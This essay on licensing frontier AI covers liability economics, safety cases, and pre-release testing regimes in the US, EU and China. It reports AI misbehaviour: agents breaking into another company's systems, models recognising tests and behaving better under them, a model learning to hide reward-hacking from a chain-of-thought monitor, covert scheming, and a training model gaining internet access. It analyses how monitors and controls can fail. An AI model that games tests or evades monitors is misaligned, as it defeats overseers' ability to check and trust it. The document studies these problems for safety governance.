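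In December 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Safe before sale* by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. Stein and Dunlop proposed approval points during a model's life at which the developer would have to prove safety to a regulator with wide access to the developer's models and records.

In a 2024 article, the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed licences for AI in high-risk fields. They were more concerned with how people use AI than with how powerful it is. Before deployment, the developer would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. A cheap program that ranks job applicants could therefore need a licence, while Anderljung and colleagues would leave it to other laws.

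### Salvador's licence to train

Cole Salvador's proposal is the most detailed of the group. He modelled it on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration as the regulator.

Salvador's proposal would require a company to get permission before using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The company's application would describe the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and data centre security, and forecast how capable the model would be at each stage. Salvador wanted a check this early partly because a trained model is a computer file, which a foreign government could steal before its release.

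During training, the company would test saved versions of the model and compare the results with its forecasts. If a model was already among the best in the world a third of the way through, and the company expected it to improve much further, the regulator could pause the training. The company and the regulator would also agree on a list of requirements for release and a test for each one. When training ended, the company would run the tests and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the company could deploy it.

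The list is the weakest part of the scheme. Aviation rules can be very precise, such as the requirement that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador wanted the requirements for AI to be specific enough to test and comprehensive enough to guarantee that a model was ready for release. He acknowledged that these aims conflict, since a list of precise tests can omit an important danger. The writers of an AI list would have to imagine many of the accidents because they don't have a century of them to learn from, as aircraft engineers do.

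He supported his choice of the FAA by noting that American commercial aviation had suffered only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes foreign airlines, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 in the crashes of an Indonesian and an Ethiopian Boeing 737 MAX, a type the FAA had certified. It is also out of date, since a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, although a fault in the airliner's design did not cause that accident.

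### Shavell's four factors

Economists had studied the choice between requiring permission and imposing liability long before anyone considered it for AI. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identified four factors that should determine the choice.

One factor is whether the company or the government knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product better can choose precautions more sensibly than an official can, provided it expects to pay for any harm. AI developers know far more about their models than governments do, which favours liability. But sometimes nobody has the knowledge yet. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor quoted in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), observes that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out.

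Shavell also asked whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, and whether anyone would sue. If the company could go bankrupt or escape a lawsuit, the threat of liability is weaker and the case for regulation is stronger. The hospital in the case of model M has computer records of what happened. But if a model made a million scam emails slightly more convincing, few victims would ever know a model was involved.

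The last factor is administrative cost. A court acts only when something goes wrong, but a licensing body has to examine every product. Examining a few frontier models a year might be affordable, but examining every app built on them hardly would be.

Shavell concluded that liability should mainly control accidents that typically lead to lawsuits, while direct regulation should control activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. On this reasoning, the courts should deal with a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong price, but a developer should need permission to release a model that could help to start an epidemic.

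### Losses larger than the company

Suppose a company's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion a year. If the company is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that much through liability, so its expected loss is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year, a tenth of the expected cost to society.

Halving the chance of the disaster would save society $5 billion a year but the company only $0.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would refuse to pay $2 billion to do it. The company has even less incentive to make a disaster smaller. An emergency system that limited the damage to $200 billion would save society an expected $8 billion a year but would save the company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

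Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers will cover. The American nuclear pool of about $16 billion would pay for 1.6% of this loss. However, directors may have reasons other than money to avoid a catastrophe, and the threat of prison does not depend on a company's assets.

Penalties can also be too small to deter companies. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, argues that rich firms treat fines as a business expense, whereas drug companies have a strong motive to comply because they need approval.

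### Using both

In a companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) showed why a country would generally do better with both liability and regulation. Regulators lack perfect information, so they sometimes demand too much of one company and too little of another. Liability is weaker than it should be because companies may not be sued or may be unable to pay. Each can make up for some of the other's failures.

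Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson added another reason in 1990. Under a negligence rule, a careful company escapes liability, but it often cannot tell how much care a court will demand. A company relying on a procedures defence has the same problem. An invented example shows how this uncertainty can lead a company to take too little care, and how a regulator can help. The amounts are in millions of dollars a year, and a company that loses in court pays for all the harm.

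| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of losing in court if harm occurs | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Better | 20 | 70 | 90 | 50% | 55 |
| Best | 50 | 10 | 60 | 10% | 51 |

The best precautions cost society the least, but the company chooses the basic ones because it has an even chance of avoiding liability. If a regulator sets the better precautions as the minimum, the company chooses the best ones anyway, because they cost it 51 and the better ones cost it 55. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson concluded that when a country uses both regulation and liability, the regulator should set its minimum lower than it would if there were no liability. But uncertainty can also make companies take too much care, and a minimum standard does not correct that.

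In 2016 Matthew Scherer, another American lawyer, had already suggested a way to combine approval before release with liability after harm for AI. An agency would certify systems as safe, but certification would be voluntary. The developer of a certified system would be liable only for negligence, while anyone who sold an uncertified system would be strictly liable for the harm it caused. A company could therefore still sell a system the agency had not reviewed, and liability would do little to deter it from risking a disaster whose damages exceeded what it could pay.

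### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs, and Carson Ezell asked whether approval regulation could work for AI. They stressed that its strength comes from combining required tests with a veto. A drug company does more testing because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers, and it behaves well because it will need the regulator's approval for future drugs. Carpenter and Ezell listed the conditions that make this possible for drugs. Frontier AI did not clearly meet any of them in 2024. Events since then have improved some of these conditions and worsened others.

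Every box of a drug contains the same molecule, so a regulator can combine the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model is harder to identify as a single product. It changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. European guidelines of 2025 partly address this by generally treating a business as the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the original computing power. This covers large changes, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less computing power. Since late 2024, developers have also sold models that perform better when they spend longer on a question. This makes the product harder to define, because a model that is safe with a minute of computing may not be safe with a day of it.

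**An identifiable company.** Training a leading model cost more than $100 million in 2024, so there were few developers to watch. Carpenter and Ezell warned that better methods might let smaller organisations catch up. Salvador cites a model from late 2023 that outperformed the best model of 2021 at a fortieth of the size. A company may also deploy a model it did not build, and may know too little about it to test it properly. The leading developers are still easy to name, but more of them are now outside the United States.

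**Measurable risks.** Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, so the FDA knows what to look for and roughly how often to expect it. An AI regulator may be able to list a harm but not estimate its probability, and may miss the worst harm entirely. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some of the dangers have become less speculative since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but one case gives regulators little basis for estimating how often to expect another.

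**Observable tests.** The FDA knows about a drug trial before it starts, and hospitals and ethics committees observe it. An AI developer can test a model privately, repeat a test until the result looks good, and report only that result. Banks could do the same if nobody watched them, but American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Oversight of AI testing has improved in Europe, where developers of the most capable models have had a legal duty since August 2025 to evaluate them and document the results. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that required developers to report certain test results to the US government. Carpenter and Ezell were also concerned that a model might behave better in tests than in use. Developers have since reported that some of their models can detect when someone is testing them.

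**Enforceable bans.** A company that sold an unapproved drug would struggle to find doctors to prescribe it or insurers to pay for it. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone can copy. Training one takes a large data centre, which a government can find, but a company can then use the model internally without telling anybody. Enforcement has become harder in one respect, because people can now download good models from abroad.

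Carpenter and Ezell thought that the conditions for effective approval regulation might not yet exist, but that governments could create them. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to act against products already on sale, and did not require proof of safety until 1938. AI regulators could similarly use reporting rules to learn what to test before they gained a veto over releases. They admitted that gradual learning is a poor plan if the first serious accident is hard to recover from.

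### Capture and the protection of incumbents

A regulator may come to serve the companies it is supposed to control, which economists call regulatory capture. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of this and of "check-box certification", in which companies satisfy a list without becoming safer. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, for example, it delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees and did not understand how dangerous the aircraft's new flight-control software was. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way, since most of the experts work for the developers.

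Supporters of licensing reply that an agency can have its own staff and a budget that does not depend on the companies' goodwill. That reduces the risk of capture but does not remove it. A better safeguard may be to let victims sue even if the regulator approved the product, because a captured agency cannot control a jury. The rule in *Riegel* would remove this safeguard.

A licence may also protect large companies from smaller rivals. A $20 million application would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model but 20% to that of a $100 million one. Critics were suspicious of Altman's support for licensing in 2023 for this reason, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was one of many attacks on licensing.

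The usual reply is that a compute threshold exempts small companies. When Salvador wrote in 2024, no model had passed his threshold of 10^26 operations, and he suggested subsidies for any small firm that reached it. Outside researchers have since estimated that several models have passed it, including xAI's Grok 3 in 2025. The reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models and a lower one will cover more small companies.

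### Delayed benefits

Licensing could delay AI models much as the drug lag delays medicines. Salvador noted that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years, so a ten-month review like the FDA's could use up much of a model's useful life. He therefore wanted the company and the regulator to agree on the tests during the months of training, when the company would be waiting anyway.

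Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $20 billion a year and has the 1% chance of a trillion-dollar loss described above. A three-month review would cost $5 billion in lost benefits, so it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of disaster to 0.5% or less. For a model that could do only minor harm, the same review would be a waste. But a regulator has no reliable way to tell whether its review has reduced such a risk from 1% to 0.5%.

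### Open-weight and foreign models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A regulator cannot recall such a model, and the people who modify it may be impossible to trace. Supporters of licensing see this as a reason to check a model before publication. Opponents reply that a national licensing rule would stop only the country's own developers.

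The opponents' case became stronger in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. An American licensing law could have barred American businesses from offering R1 to customers, but criminals could still have downloaded the weights.

Carpenter and Ezell accepted that approval would need far more international agreement for AI than for drugs, because an AI model can do harm in countries that never approved it. They also offered some evidence that countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA, but they moved towards its standards, and many observers now consider them stricter.

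### Free speech in the United States

American developers could argue that requiring a licence to release a model is a form of censorship. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because this rule prevented him from publishing a program he had written. A federal court agreed that his source code was protected speech, but the case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

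Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that a licensing scheme with proper procedures would survive such a challenge. They think so even though, in their view, the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, and text that people produce with a model. They argue that it probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine, but they acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's function cannot easily be separated from what it expresses. They expect a law that made AI research secret to face a much harder test. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI.

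The burden of proof could be a problem for licensing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove a film is unprotected and must obtain a prompt decision from a court. If judges applied that rule to AI models, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, and the company would not have to show that it was safe. The Court has not imposed these requirements on licences that ignore the content of speech, such as permits for events in a park. It is harder to classify a test of whether a model explains how to make a weapon as either based on content or neutral toward it.

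Mark and Scher expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle than free speech. Congress would have to pass a new statute, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an old one. The agency would then have to consult the public on its rules and defend them in court, and by the time it finished, developers might have replaced the models the rules were meant to cover.

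## What evidence of safety an AI developer can offer, 2024 to 2026

Every proposal to license AI assumes that developers could supply evidence worth judging. Since 2024, researchers and companies have mostly tried to organise that evidence as a safety case, the kind of structured argument that British nuclear operators have to maintain. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A footnote equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk, without setting a threshold.

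### Inability, control and alignment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three arguments that AI safety cases typically use. The inability argument is that the model lacks a dangerous capability. The control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has that capability. The alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

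The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest to support. If skilled testers spend a month trying to make a model break into a practice network and never succeed, it probably cannot break into a network for a customer either. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, no developer of comparable agents could plausibly claim that its agents are unable to do the same.

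A control argument assumes that the model might try to cause harm. The developer restricts what the model can reach, monitors what it does, and has testers attack those safeguards, often using a model instructed to defeat them. The developer doesn't need to know what the model would do without the safeguards, but the testers have to be at least as resourceful as the model.

Alignment is the hardest to demonstrate, because a model that behaves well only in tests gets the same test results as one that always behaves well. A high average score does not rule out bad behaviour because, as van Lier and colleagues point out, even a very closely aligned system might learn behaviour that people find unacceptable.

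OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring during training. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as a model gains broader access in deployment. The case for safety therefore depends more on alignment, the hardest part to prove, as more people are exposed to the model.

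### Thirty billion test sessions

The most direct evidence would be a very large number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one serious incident in ten years from model M, the invented AI agent that runs a billion sessions a year. Ten years of use is 10 billion sessions, so the limit is 1 in 10 billion a session. By the rule of three, which turns a clean test record into an upper limit on risk, the company needs

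3 × 10 billion = 30 billion

failure-free test sessions to support that figure with 95% confidence. Customers would take thirty years to run that many.

If each test cost a penny, the programme would cost £300 million, more than the £200 million the hospital lost. A single incident during testing would raise the requirement to about 47 billion sessions. The company could combine results from successive versions of M only by assuming that each version was at least as safe as the one before. At the pace of ordinary use, testing would finish decades after the company had stopped selling M.

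A looser limit requires proportionally fewer incident-free sessions. A limit of one incident a week would require about 58 million. A large developer might manage that, but nobody would license a product that might break into a hospital every week.

### A short safety case for model M

The company claims that M, when office customers use it with the safeguards described, will break into an outsider's computers in no more than 1 in 10 billion sessions. It cannot test the whole claim directly, but it can divide the claim into parts that it can test, as nuclear engineers do with a fault tree. The argument has three steps.

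| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| M attempts a break-in in at most 1 in 1 million sessions (weakest step) | No attempts in 3 million test sessions modelled on office work | Real work may differ from the tests, and M may recognise them |
| A monitor misses at most 1 attempt in 100 | It caught all 300 attempts that testers staged | M's own attempts may look different from staged ones |
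| Network restrictions fail against at most 1 in 100 of the attempts that the monitor misses | They stopped all 300 staged attempts | An attempt that escapes the monitor may be unusually good at getting past the restrictions too |

Multiplying the three limits gives

1/1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 billion sessions.

The company has reached the regulator's figure with about 3 million tests instead of 30 billion, but only by assuming that its three figures are high enough and that the safeguards fail independently. Each figure is a 95% limit, so the chance that at least one is too low could be about 14%. The second and third steps may also fail together, like two diesel generators in the same flood. If one attempt in 1,000 defeats both safeguards for the same reason, the expected number of break-ins rises from one in ten years to about 1.1 a year. If every attempt that escapes the monitor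 also gets through the restrictions, it rises to ten a year.

The first step is even weaker. The safeguards have been tested against staged attacks, but the estimate of how often M attempts a break-in rests entirely on sessions in which it made no attempt. If M never attempts a break-in during a test but does so once in 1,000 real sessions, the same safeguards would let through 100 break-ins a year.

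A monitor this sensitive would also raise false alarms. If it raised one for every 1,000 sessions, the staff would have to find at most about 1,000 real attempts a year among a million false alarms, or roughly one in every thousand alarms.

### When tests differ from use, or a model recognises them

Even 30 billion test sessions without a break-in could support the wrong conclusion if the tests leave out something that occurs in real use. Suppose that 1% of customers' sessions involve something the testers left out, such as a shared folder containing another organisation's passwords, and that M breaks in during 1 in 10 million of those sessions. M would then break in once a year, and tests without such a folder would not reveal the problem, however many were run.

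A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. If M recognised nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, only 3 billion of the 30 billion sessions would count as evidence, and they would support a limit of one incident a year instead of one in ten years. If M recognised every test that offered an opportunity to break in, none of the tests would count. Test scenarios often have telltale features, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity, and training can teach a model to behave differently when they are present, without anything like human suspicion.

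One way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Because the question told the models what to look for, the result measures what they can detect when asked, and they may detect tests less often unprompted.

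Researchers can also search what a model writes for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This figure excludes any recognition that the model did not write down, and many of the audit's scenarios were more contrived than ordinary work. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognition, harmful behaviour increased in some scenarios, so recognition had probably made the model look safer than it was.

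Both figures are more than a year old and concern models that stronger ones have since replaced, so they are good evidence that the problem exists but poor estimates of its current size. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers track test recognition and set specific blocking thresholds for it. Such a threshold will be hard to interpret, because the measured rate could fall if tests become more realistic or if models stop mentioning them.

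### What a model's written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A second program, called a monitor, can check this text for signs of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect such behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down a plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

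OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. The 95% figure therefore applies to a model trained without that penalty, and it is below the 99% that M's safety case requires.

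Monitors do worse when a model has little need to reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A break-in takes many steps, so it probably resembles the programming tasks more than the multiple-choice questions. This is encouraging for M's monitor, provided the developer never rewards or penalises what M writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 include this precaution, since they would prevent automated graders from seeing the reasoning.

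InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If so, a monitor's score on one model will tend to overstate how well the monitor works on the next, and the company will have to test it again for each version.

### Lessons from older safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of its method. In their account, AI safety cases tend to justify a release by reporting that the developer could find nothing wrong with the model. Aircraft engineers also test their products, for instance against bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe mainly because of how they designed it. A safety case should therefore begin before training and continue until the developer retires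 the model.

For M, the developer would record the hazards it identified, why it chose its training data and methods, what it did about each hazard, and who accepted the remaining risk. Engineers keep this record in a hazard log. Without one, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision somebody has already made.

The comparison with aircraft assumes that design decisions have predictable effects. An engineer can calculate how much more force a thicker fan blade will withstand, but a developer cannot calculate how much less often M will break into a hospital if hacking manuals are removed from its training data. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. Records from the whole life of a model would therefore be good evidence of the developer's diligence, which a procedures defence requires, but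 much weaker evidence of the failure rate that a licence would depend on.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, reduced the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this example to suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But the tests were designed to provoke scheming, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that a model's awareness of being tested reduced scheming, and could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

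Their answer to the largest risks is also incomplete. They observe that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems infinitely severe, and suggest that the ALARP principle helps by letting a developer stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so ALARP would forbid the release. A regulator would have to put a finite value on the loss or set a separate limit on its probability.

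Feakins and colleagues are more convincing when they question which harms a safety case should cover. An influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues defined catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. M's £200 million break-in would fall outside that definition, even though the same flaw might cause a far larger loss next time.

Their sample argument, which they offer as an illustration, is also too narrow. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, but it covers only two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour by the model. A real safety case would also have to argue that the list of hazards was complete, and nobody knows how to do that for a general-purpose model.

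### Certifying a publicly chosen failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that before anyone tests a system, a public authority should decide how often it may fail. The authority would also define the conditions in which the system must meet that standard, such as how much glare a car's camera has to cope with. The developer would then run a statistical test, and the system would pass only if the upper limit on its failure rate was no higher than the chosen figure.

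Separating these two decisions is the best part of the proposal. Engineers can't derive the acceptable number of deaths from test data, just as they can't derive a speed limit from the strength of a car. If the authority has to publish that number, people who bear the risk can object to it.

The test itself is harder to defend. Its method, called RoMA, saves effort by measuring how close the network comes to failing. It alters a picture slightly many times and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If that confidence averages 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the network fails when it exceeds 40%, a failure lies six standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, this happens about once in a billion times. A thousand altered pictures could produce that estimate without a single failure, but they could not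 show that confidence follows the bell curve that far from the average.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee assumes a normal distribution and that language models often violate this assumption when testers introduce typing errors. They argue that the method can still be accurate, and cite a case in which it estimated a score of 94.44% when the true value was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the limit of one failure in a billion that they use in their example of a car's emergency braking system.

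The next stage makes the problem worse. To cover more than one picture, the procedure averages the results for a random sample and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average may lie from the true one. For the developer to be 99% sure that the true rate is no more than one in a billion above the average, the formula requires about

ln(100) / (2 × (10^−9)^2) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18 pictures.

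At a million pictures a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Simply counting failures would need 4.6 billion independent trials without one.

The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl say that full validation would require a deployed system. Their certificate excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the chosen range. Both exclusions would matter for M, whose customers may try to misuse it and whose worst failure may occur in a situation nobody listed. M also has no single confidence score to measure how close a long session came to a break-in. A regulator could adopt a public failure rate and still have no way to verify that M met it.

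### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented new routes. Before deployment, a model that reaches either threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development.

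Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas established industries consider how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, as in aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. For example, a bank might run M for a million sessions a year on a closed network, while other customers run it for a billion sessions a year with internet access. M has the same capability in both settings, but the second gives it a thousand times as many opportunities to cause harm and more computers to reach.

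The objection is sound, but a capability threshold is easier to check than a risk limit. Testers can find out in weeks whether a model can break into a practice network, while nobody can confirm a risk of 1 in 10 billion. A developer could use both by setting a risk limit and then working out which safeguards would keep the risk from a model with a given capability below that limit. The calculation would rest on uncertain estimates, as M's safety case does, but outsiders could see and challenge them.

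Stelling and colleagues found little of this reasoning when they scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated limit, outsiders cannot hold a company to one. The scores are for written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. The criteria also come from a framework that one of the researchers had helped to propose.

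Some developers consider only marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could then rise across the industry without anyone noticing. The American 510(k) route for medical devices has the same weakness.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories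 and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify how the thresholds would be enforced.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that making such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers have not seen before.

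The requirement would apply much earlier than a check before sale, which would have come too late for the break-in of July 2026. It is also narrower, since the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines call for developers to clean training data, avoid rewarding agents for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

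According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

An individual veto is harder to override than a minority vote, and the performance reviews give managers a personal reason to read the safety case carefully. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to finish, whereas an FDA reviewer earns nothing from a drug's sales.

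OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before using it more broadly inside the company. By 18 November it had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It was training frontier models without live internet access, and had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

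IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that those safeguards failed on 20 September, when a configuration fault gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI has since described a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds. These measures are good evidence that the company will accept delays, but outsiders cannot use them to estimate how often the next safeguard will fail.

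Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has also asked for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". These would fill a gap, because a developer can now write its own safety claim, choose the evidence for it and decide whether that evidence is good enough.

### What system cards and outside evaluators can establish

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Its firmest findings concern what the model can do. One successful break-in on a practice network proves that the model can do this in those conditions. A failed attempt proves less because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. The wording of a test can also affect the result. Levy and Perl cite research in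 which trivial format changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

A regulator could therefore learn from M's system card which dangerous tasks M had completed, how it compared with its predecessor, and which safeguards the testers had defeated. The card could not establish a rate of one incident in 10 billion sessions. It would also describe M only as tested, and the developer might change the model or its safeguards a month later.

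Outside evaluators can check the developer's results and try things its staff did not think of. How much they find depends on their access. Levy and Perl see an advantage in their test needing only the system's inputs and outputs. Ziosi and colleagues consider this access insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment, and cite evidence that it misses risks that deeper access would reveal. Ziosi and colleagues have the better argument for M, since an evaluator who could examine M's training records and internal workings might find a reason to expect a failure too rare to appear in tests. But deeper access could expose the developer's designs to theft, and researchers have not settled how to protect both sides.

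Evaluators may also depend on the company they are judging. In many early audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and might have been able to stop the assessor from publishing bad results. European device makers also choose and pay their certifiers, but a certifier can withhold the certificate. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a regulator's list of auditors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

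Only real use would supply billions of sessions. If M's first year passed without an incident, the rule of three would support an upper limit of three incidents a year, thirty times the rate the regulator wanted. Even that limit would assume that somebody noticed every break-in and traced it to M, but the public databases of AI incidents that Ziosi and colleagues describe rely on voluntary reports. Any failure in this evidence would already have happened to a real hospital.

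## Pre-release checks on AI in law and in practice, 2023 to 2026

Governments have started checking AI models before release, although nobody can yet measure a failure as rare as model M's. China requires companies to pass a test. The European Union mostly has companies assess the risks of their own models. The United States relies on voluntary testing, although it forced two models off the market in June 2026.

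### China's filing system

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Since August 2023, the measures have required any company offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion to assess the service's security and file details with the authorities. This requirement covers almost any public chatbot, but not a model that a company uses only internally or sells only abroad.

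In practice, officials treat the filing of a large model as permission to launch, although the older rules on algorithms that the measures refer to let a company file within ten working days after launch. The company tests its model and sends the provincial cyberspace office the results, the test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials then question the model themselves before the national administration accepts the filing. The administration had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024. A business that only builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler local registration.

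The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and sets the pass rates:

- The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It asks at least 300 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It asks at least 300 questions that the model ought to answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

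The third test stops a company from passing the other two with a model that refuses everything. Reviewers also test the training data by reading at least 4,000 samples, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That is tolerable for rude or biased answers, which regulators can count and companies can correct. But a regulator would learn almost nothing about M from this test, because M's break-in is extremely rare and is an action rather than an answer. Many of the 31 risks are also political, such as content that undermines "core socialist values", so a model can fail for reasons that few people elsewhere would consider related to safety.

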